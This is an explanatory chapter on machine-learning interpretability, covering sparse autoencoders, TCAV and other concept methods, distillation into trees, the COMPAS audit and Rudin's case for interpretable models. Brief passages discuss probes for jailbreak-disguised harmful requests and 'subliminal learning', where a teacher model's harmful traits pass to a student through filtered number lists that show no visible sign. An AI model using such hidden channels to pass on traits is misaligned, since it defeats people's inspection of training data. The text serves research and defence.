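In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run every text through one model instead of asking a language model about each text separately. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into features people can often name, such as "mentions of dogs". Each text is marked yes or no for about 61,500 features. Comparing collections by these features revealed larger differences than asking a language model to propose differences, and the language model approach cost two to eight times as much.

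The team applied this to 10,000 of the examples used to train Tülu 3, an open language model. Prompts with mathematics and lists tended to have answers that expressed hope. The researchers read them and found that many answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written the examples.

This suggested that Tülu had learned the habit, so the researchers tested it with new prompts. Tülu used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even when the problem was about coding, while a comparable Llama model never used it.

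### Describing preference data

Companies also train language models on preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The data shows which answer they chose, but usually not why. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method to look for those reasons before training a model on the data.

They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the paired answers. It has only 32 features, about four of them active for any pair, so the results are quick to read. A typical sparse autoencoder has over 10,000, which people still have to review by hand according to *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model then uses only the description to judge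 which answer in each of 300 new pairs has more of the feature. The researchers discard a description if these judgements do not match the feature's actual values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length.

The results differed sharply between the seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the other answer was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixed these datasets could train a model on contradictory preferences.

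The 32 features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, while a language model trained on the same choices reached 0.766. Some participants in one dataset had written down their reasons, and the method never used these explanations. At least one active feature matched the written reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the data. The researchers took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the votes, and trained a model to predict which answers people prefer. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores barely changed. The feature had therefore identified votes that affected what the model learned.

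Readers can still misinterpret the descriptions. In another dataset, Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked, rather than because the participants disliked environmentalism. A model trained on these votes might learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

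### Rare cases in written summaries

Descriptions miss small groups for much the same reason prototypes do. A trait found in 1% of one collection and never in the other has a validity of only 0.01, even if it is the most important difference. A random set of five texts from the first collection would include an example only about 5% of the time, so the proposer would rarely suggest it.

Labelling every text with the same features can help find unusual combinations of those features. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with such combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

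But this method can find only what its features cover. About 4,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features had no description, possibly because the company that made it had removed many of the harmful ones. An analyst looking for dangerous material could therefore miss it.

An analyst can apply the idea of criticisms here by reading some of the texts that fit none of the descriptions. This won't reveal everything a model might learn, because models can pick up some traits from text that shows no readable sign of them.

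## Extracting concepts that people can name

Explaining an image classifier by the importance of each pixel produces 89,401 values for a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, and these values are hard to summarize across photographs because no pixel has a fixed meaning. The middle pixel may show a stripe in one photograph of a zebra and grass in the next, so its average importance over a thousand such photographs doesn't show whether stripes matter. To find out, someone would have to look at the photographs one by one.

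Concept extraction is the search for patterns in a network's internal activity that match properties people can name, such as stripes. Stripes are the same property wherever they appear in a picture, so the explanation "stripes raise the zebra score" can hold for a whole class of photographs, and anyone who has seen a zebra can judge whether it makes sense. Concept extraction is useful for models that take in pixels or fragments of words. The loan model hardly needs it, because its three features already have names.

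### Testing a concept with TCAV

The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV examines one layer of a trained network at a time, using its activations, the numbers the layer's units output for a given input.

1. The user collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. These need not come from the training data.
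2. The user runs both sets through the network and records the layer's activations.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each photograph $x$ of a class, such as zebras, the user calculates how fast the class score $h$ rises when the activations $f(x)$ move in that direction: $S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$.
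5. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two units, the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four photographs of zebras.

| Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−1) | −1.4 |

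Two of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The score depends only on the signs of the values, so it would still be 0.5 if the last value were −0.01.

Any set of photographs, even an unrelated set, produces a direction, and any direction produces a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A concept with scores consistently near 0 would pass this test, because moving towards it nearly always lowers the class score. In one network, directions for dots had seemed important for recognising zebras but failed the test.

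In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, as expected. It also linked women with aprons, although neither network had been trained to classify gender. Using just 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine, it showed that arms mattered for recognising dumbbells.

Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight. She would have found it much harder to comment on a list of important pixels.

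The direction can only be as good as the examples used to define it. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the people in the example photographs wore suits. A user who tested a model for "CEO" might therefore be measuring its response to clothing instead.

### Captions written into photographs

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly.

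TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the scores reflected this. For cucumbers, networks trained on less reliable captions had higher accuracy without captions and higher TCAV scores for the picture.

The researchers then showed 50 online workers saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most. The maps came from the network with no wrong captions and the one with only wrong captions. In each of six tasks, workers looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They got the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

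This is good evidence against using those maps to answer this question, but it does not show that TCAV helps people, because the workers never saw a TCAV score. The comparison also favoured TCAV because the researchers had already chosen the two concepts it would test.

### Finding concepts without labelled examples

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) proposed ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE cuts 50 photographs of a class into segments at three sizes, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It then resizes each segment to fill the network's input and groups segments that produce similar activations. After removing segments that fit their group poorly, it treats each group as a concept and gives it a TCAV score.

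The team applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Thirty participants spotted the segment that did not belong with the others 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word, with an average of 56% giving the most common answer or a synonym.

For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, so someone could have noticed this pattern before training too.

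They also scattered pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these jumbled images. For those classes, it evidently did not need the pieces to form an animal or a ship, though a person reading "stripes, zebra" might assume it did.

*FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual classifier in TCAV and ACE with a faster calculation. The two versions gave similar explanations, with TCAV scores of 0.78 and 0.73 for the most salient ACE concepts.

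ACE puts each segment in a single group, even a segment that shows both stripes and grass. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to describe each piece of an image as a sum of concepts in different amounts. If the direction for stripes is (1, 0, 1) and the direction for grass is (0, 1, 1), a piece with activations (2, 1, 3) contains two units of stripes and one of grass. CRAFT then measures each concept's importance with Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the model's output comes from varying the amount of that concept.

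Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat these methods as versions of one problem, called dictionary learning. Let $A$ be a table of activations with one row for each piece of an image. The task is to find

$\min_{U,V} \lVert A - UV \rVert^2$

where each row of $V$ is the direction of one concept (the "dictionary") and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a piece contains. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be:

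| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, as in ACE | Each piece has exactly one concept | No mixtures |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions are perpendicular | Amounts can be negative |
| NMF, as in CRAFT | No negative numbers | Concepts can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | Each input has few active concepts | There can be far more concepts than units |

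A negative amount is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a photograph with minus two units of grass looks like.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, introduced in the previous section as a way to label texts, are now the most common of these methods for language models. Researchers use them because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that involves many units. An autoencoder for a layer of 2,304 units might therefore be built to extract 73,728 concepts.

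In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give the standard objective, averaged over many activations $x$:

$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$

The encoder turns $x$ into a long list of amounts $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the amounts. Raising $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use less of each concept and fewer concepts at a time.

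Describing the activations (2, 1, 3) as two units of stripes and one of grass gives no error and a penalty of $3\lambda$. Dropping the grass gives (2, 0, 2), with an error of 2 and a penalty of $2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is more than 2, the description without grass has the lower loss. So a description can leave out a concept that is present but weak, because including it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

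### Concept bottleneck models

Designers can instead use a concept bottleneck model, which has the concepts built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It predicts signs such as bone spurs and calculates the grade from those predictions alone. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that prediction and see how the grade changes.

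The designers need training data in which someone has labelled every concept. Such labels are hard to obtain, and the concepts reflect the assumptions of the people who chose them.

The predicted concepts can also carry information that their names do not cover. Researchers call this leakage, though it is different from the data leakage described earlier. Suppose a lender trains a bottleneck model with one concept, "financial strain", meaning a missed payment or high debt. For applicants under strain, the model outputs 0.90 if they have held their job for over a year and 0.95 if they have not. Its final step can learn to turn 0.90 into a score of 50 and 0.95 into 70. The explanation would attribute the whole score of 70 to financial strain, although 20 of those points came from the short time in the job.

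Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model used only two concepts: whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. It still predicted whether other digits were odd or even with accuracy well above chance, which would be impossible if the concepts contained only the information their names suggest. Rounding each concept to yes or no prevents this kind of leakage, but it may lower accuracy. After rounding, the model in the loan example could no longer distinguish new employees from the rest.

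Bottleneck models are explainable by design, while TCAV, ACE and CRAFT are post hoc. A sparse autoencoder is post hoc when people use it to explain the model whose activations it analyses, but pre hoc when they use it to describe preference data before training a different model on that data.

### Testing whether concepts help predict a model

One way to judge an explanation is to see whether people who have it can predict what the model will do. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) automated this test in *ConSim*, using a language model in place of people. The simulated user first reads a description of the task, with or without a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It usually then sees some examples of the classifier's answers, before predicting the classifier's answers for new texts. The new texts come without explanations, which could give the answers away.

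The team tried this with classifiers of biographies, film reviews and tweets, in 24,560 combinations of settings. They compared five concept extraction methods against two baselines, one that treated single units as concepts and one that gave no explanation.

NMF ranked first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. On a scale where 50 is a tie, NMF scored 65 against no explanation but only 53 against single units, so extracting concepts did only slightly better than the simpler approach. The sparse autoencoders did not include the latest improvements.

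The explanations made no detectable difference when the simulated user could see the class names. A language model can already guess that a text about heart operations describes a surgeon, so it has little need for the concepts. The explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". Nobody has shown that real people would rank the methods in the same order.

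The test is part of *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a free software library for explaining language models. The library splits a model in two, extracts concepts from the activations at the split, labels those concepts, and estimates how much each one affects the output. It offers 15 ways to extract concepts and three ways to label them.

Its documentation describes a user debugging a model that recognises emotions. Attributions highlight plausible words, but many of the answers are wrong. The concepts suggest that the model does not separate fear from sadness properly, and further checks show that two data sources number the emotions differently. The concepts narrow the search, but the user still has to look at the data to find the fault.

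### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

If a model's internal representation of a concept helps explain the model, it should also help detect that concept in new text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The simplest method averaged the activations for texts with the concept and subtracted the average for texts without it, giving a direction much like a concept activation vector. Its AUC for detecting concepts was 0.942, compared with 0.695 for sparse autoencoder features chosen by their published labels.

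Those labels caused much of the problem. When the researchers used labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, AUC rose to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words in the text reached 0.914, so even the better features gave little advantage.

*AxBench* also tested steering, which means strengthening a concept inside a model while it writes. This is a stricter test of an explanation, because strengthening a feature that represents baseball should make the model write about baseball. On a scale from 0 to 2, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, the difference between averages scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. In this test, choosing features with labelled texts slightly lowered the sparse autoencoders' score, to 0.157.

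In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested on 113 datasets whether someone who already had five standard methods would gain anything by adding classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. They found no overall gain, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes several early results that looked promising until the team found a stronger baseline.

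In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). A linear classifier trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak that were not in its training data. A single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

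The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but still found them useful for exploring data. For example, the autoencoders had quickly shown that harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, so a classifier could have learned the formatting instead of the intent.

The researcher Sam Marks objected that this experiment does not test whether sparse autoencoders find the right concepts. Even a perfect set of concepts might not produce a classifier that works better on new cases. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that should not matter. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against the method. Either harmful intent is not a single concept in the model, or the autoencoder failed to find it.

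Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from ours. A classifier trained on human labels would find our concept, but an explanation of the model should describe the model's own. This seems to me the best reason not to judge explanations by detection alone. It also suggests testing whether a feature predicts the model's behavior, such as refusals.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known concepts. When some concepts were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of them, nearly all from the most common. Yet these three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so someone who didn't know the true concepts might think they had succeeded.

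The team then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random or close to random. Descriptions of their features matched the text almost as well as those for ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. In one version the restriction was fairly loose, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical and 0 perpendicular) and could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. Even so, a feature with a convincing description may not be one of the concepts the model uses.

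In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show that some features affect what a model writes. They matched features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the best matches, up to 50 per site. When they strengthened these features in one of the *AxBench* models, the scores came close to those *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better.

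The results are not directly comparable, because the tags were simpler than the original labels and prompting improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the features that matched best, while *AxBench* sampled its concepts from a published list. Their results therefore support using carefully checked features in an explanation, but not trusting every label in a published list.

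## Distilling a model into one that can be read

To distil a model, an analyst runs a set of inputs through it, records its outputs and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. Most distillation needs only these outputs, whereas concept extraction needs access to a network's internal activity. If the student is a short decision tree or a few rules, people can read it as a description of the original model.

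### Softened probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to shrink large networks, and they noticed that a classifier's probabilities for the wrong answers contain useful information. For example, a classifier is unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student network that sees only the label "BMW" cannot learn this difference.

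A network first calculates a number called a logit, $z_i$, for each class, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$q_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability at temperature 5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

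The order stays the same, but at temperature 5 the wrong answers are large enough to affect training. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to temperature 1 afterwards. If the correct labels are known, the student can learn from both:

$L = w\,T^2\,H(p, q) + (1-w)\,H(y, q')$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a set of probabilities matches its target. The first part compares the softened probabilities of the teacher, $p$, and the student, $q$. The second compares the correct label $y$ with the student's ordinary probabilities $q'$. Softening shrinks the gradients of the first part by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so the formula multiplies that part by $T^2$ to compensate.

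On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for other digits, such as a 2 that looks slightly like a 3.

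### Replacing the teacher or describing it

The students in those experiments were smaller neural networks, which run faster but are no easier to read. Distillation helps explain a model only if the student is interpretable.

If the student replaces the teacher, its own workings explain every decision, and it should be judged on its accuracy. If the teacher stays in use, the student is only a post hoc approximation, and people need to know its fidelity to the teacher.

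Suppose an analyst trains a tree on the lender's decisions for the 1,000 past applicants. The tree "refuse if M or D" (a missed payment or high debt) matches every decision. It leaves out J, the short time in the job, because J's 20 points never change a decision. A student trained on the scores would have to include J. A student trained on the decisions would also have to include it if the lender lowered the threshold to 30, because the lender would then refuse 225 past applicants whose only problem was a short time in the job.

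The shorter rule "refuse if M" matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions, but a rule that approved everyone would match 750. All 50 disagreements are applicants with high debt and no missed payment, so the rule gets 50 of the 250 refusals wrong, and readers would not learn from it that debt matters.

Another 150 refused applicants have both problems. The rule gives the right decision for them, but it wrongly implies that they would have got the loan without the missed payment. Their debt alone would have led to a refusal. The rule therefore correctly explains the refusal for only 50 of the 250 refused applicants. If the lender actually used "refuse if M" to decide, the same explanation would be correct for everyone.

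### Extracting a tree from a network

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, which builds a tree by sending queries to a network. It labels the training records with the network's answers and then adds questions one at a time, always at the end point $n$ with the highest value of

$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$

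where reach is the share of cases that arrive there. In the loan data, suppose the first question is about a missed payment. The "yes" branch has a value of 0, because the lender refuses everyone in it. The "no" branch contains 80% of applicants, and "approve" is right for 750 of those 800, so its value is 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05. TREPAN would ask its next question there, about debt. It can also ask whether at least a certain number of conditions hold, so "at least one of M and D" would cover the whole loan rule in one question.

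As an ordinary decision tree branches, it has fewer records on which to base each new question. TREPAN invents extra cases and runs them through the network, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before it chooses each question. It draws each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. High debt without a missed payment would appear in 16% of the invented loan applicants, compared with 5% of the real ones, which makes the role of debt easier to detect. But some invented cases may combine values that never occur together in practice.

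Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on new records:

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree (C4.5) accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

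The extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the labels, though for promoters the difference could be due to chance. The promoter tree also matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network's predictions.

TREPAN uses only a network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure, and shows that this can find a decision tree faster than the best known methods for learning one from data or queries.

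Frosst and Hinton (2017) meant the tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* to replace the network. Each question in the tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each end point holds fixed probabilities for the classes. The explanation of a prediction is the list of questions along the most likely path. On handwritten digits, a tree trained on the labels reached 94.45% accuracy, a distilled tree 96.76% and the network 99.21%. Distillation also raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% at predicting the outcome of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% at recognising letters, where the network reached 95.9%.

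A path through the digit tree can have eight questions, each with a weight for every pixel. People can view the weights as pictures, and in a smaller tree one picture showed the two strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. The letter data consists of numerical measurements, so a tree trained on it has no such pictures.

A larger student model can be less faithful to its teacher than a smaller one. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a power-grid controller into a tree with 199 nodes and a forest with 190,628. The tree matched the controller's first choice in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%.

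### Auditing a risk score from outside

Auditors often cannot run new cases through a commercial model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) needed only past cases with their features, the commercial model's scores and what happened later. They trained two models of the kind Caruana had used for pneumonia, which add up a contribution from each feature and show each contribution as a graph. One model predicted the score and the other predicted the outcome. If the two graphs for a feature differ, the commercial model may be using that feature in a way the outcomes do not support.

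The method worked on scores whose inputs were known. One score for weapon possession gave 3 points for one sign and 1 point for each of two others, and the student model recovered exactly those numbers. A Chicago police score used 8 of the 16 available features, and the student gave weight only to those 8. The unused features included race and sex.

The team then examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The two models agreed about the number of earlier offences. But the student of the score gave African American defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes supported. (The outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.)

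However, the student's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more flexible students did no better. The student also tended to do badly on the same cases as the outcome model, with a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13. This suggests that COMPAS uses information missing from the data. The graph for race could reflect some of this missing information, so the result is a good reason to investigate COMPAS but does not show that it uses race.

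### Distilling language models into trees, rules and concepts

Language models are now often used as teachers. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the names of a dataset's features and asks it for simple rules, such as "age is at least 20". A few labelled examples determine how the rules are arranged in a tree, and the language model can then override the answer at an end point. With two examples per class, these trees had an average accuracy of 0.753 on eight datasets, compared with 0.637 for ordinary trees. The advantage can disappear with more data, and with 48 examples from one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.855 and the tree 0.840. These results measure accuracy, not fidelity to the language model, so they support using the tree to make decisions but reveal little about how the language model would decide.

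In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity directly. They took language models trained to classify texts, translated their internal activity into words, and fitted rules to the words that best separated the models' decisions. On average over six tasks, a rule with one word matched 76.7% of decisions and a rule with 16 words matched 88.8%. The match rate for 16-word rules ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam.

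The words in such a rule are usually active at other words in the text, so the rule is not a list of keywords. In a complaint that a film was "soooo bad", for example, the word "amazing" was active at "soooo". On average, only 9.8% of activations coincided with the word itself.

A student can also score well on fidelity by being right whenever the teacher is right. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at 281 texts that the classifiers had got wrong. Their rules repeated the mistake in 66.2% of cases. Rules based on the actual words repeated it in 50.9%, about what guessing would give.

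They then trained a small network to predict the 16 internal words from the text, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. Training this network on the classifier's decisions as well raised agreement with those decisions from 91.1% to 93.3%, but made the network worse at predicting which words had been active, and so at reproducing the evidence behind the decisions.

Other student models use concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model for recognising hate speech whose concepts are simple adjectives, because a language model can judge how well an adjective fits a text. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) built a student model to imitate a fraud detector's score. The student predicts which concepts apply to a payment and takes a weighted sum of those predictions. Its fidelity was 91.43% for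 one detector and 97.10% for another. Fidelity here is 100% minus the average error in the score, not the share of decisions that match, and even a small error can reverse a decision near the threshold.

In *Cutting the Black Box*, Atienza, Bresson and colleagues try to make a student model reach its teacher's answers for the same reasons. They train the student so that its intermediate results can predict the teacher's internal activity, and vice versa. This is stricter than matching answers, but two models can contain the same information and still use it differently.

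Some student models write their explanations in prose. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a small language model to reproduce both a black box's estimates and an existing explanation of them. The quality of the writing was independent of the quality of the estimates, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the estimate is right.

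A student can also take over only part of the teacher's work. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree handles a case only if it has a rule that the language model has confirmed in more than one episode. A separate safety breaker handles some of the other cases, and the rest go back to the language model. The tree's rules explain only the decisions the tree makes, so the others need a different explanation.

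### Rudin's argument for using interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations making serious decisions about people should not rely on approximations at all. If a student matched its teacher perfectly, the teacher would be unnecessary. A student that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person reading an explanation may not know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

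Even a student that always gives the right answer can mislead people about the reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. If these are correlated with race, a student could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race, even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

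Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more. For COMPAS, Rudin describes a model of three rules, learned from real outcomes, that predicts arrest for:

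- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) finds that earlier convictions alone appear to account for all of the COMPAS score's predictive power, though it reports serious problems with the dataset. A simpler model with fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

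The algorithm behind the three rules minimises

$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$

so a larger $\lambda$ produces a shorter list. If each condition in the loan rule counted as one rule, adding debt to "refuse if M" would correct 5% of cases, and the algorithm would leave debt out whenever $\lambda$ was above 0.05. An interpretable model can therefore ignore something important, but at least everyone can see that it does.

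Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

One reply is that interpretable models are not always as accurate as black boxes. When Bento and colleagues allowed 5% of honest payments to be flagged, their best black box caught 68.31% of fraud and a model with built-in concepts caught 60.59%. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) also prefer interpretable models in principle, but note in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that simpler models do poorly on raw brain scans. Rudin accepts that good interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but says this is justified when the stakes are high.

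Acun and Nasraoui point out that interpretable models do not explain black boxes already in use. An auditor examining COMPAS cannot replace it, so an imperfect student model may be the best evidence available.

The organisation that runs a black box can deal with part of the 10% problem by running the student on each case and withholding the student's explanation when it disagrees with the black box. With "refuse if M", the lender would withhold the explanation from the 50 applicants refused only for debt. But it would still give misleading reasons to the 150 with both problems, because the two models agree on those cases.

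Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions like the loan, where the features are few and already have names. In the home-equity example in the first section, the readable model came within 0.01 of the black box. For photographs and free text, organisations will often have to choose between an approximate explanation and a less accurate model.

### Traits hidden in a teacher's data

Developers often distil language models by having a teacher write text and training a student on it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60%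 of the time, up from 12% before the training.

The same happened when the researchers used a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers, even though they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different starting models. The researchers proved a limited result that helps explain why. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student's parameters away from the teacher's and will generally move them closer. The numbers here have no meaningful connection with owls, whereas Hinton's student learned about 3s from probabilities that plainly referred to 3s.

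This limits what anyone can learn by inspecting training data. A reader could find the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the data for Tülu 3, but a list of numbers contains no sentence about owls, and the language models that the researchers asked to look for the trait did not reliably find it. A developer who uses generated data should therefore record which model wrote it and what that model was trained from, then test the student's behaviour directly. Using a teacher with a different starting model from the student's also reduces the risk.

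These experiments used simple traits and artificial tasks, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary development. The mechanism also does not apply to a short decision tree, which shares no starting parameters with its teacher. A tree can still copy a teacher's bias, but the bias will appear in its questions or answers, where people can look for it.

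## Explaining one decision with LIME

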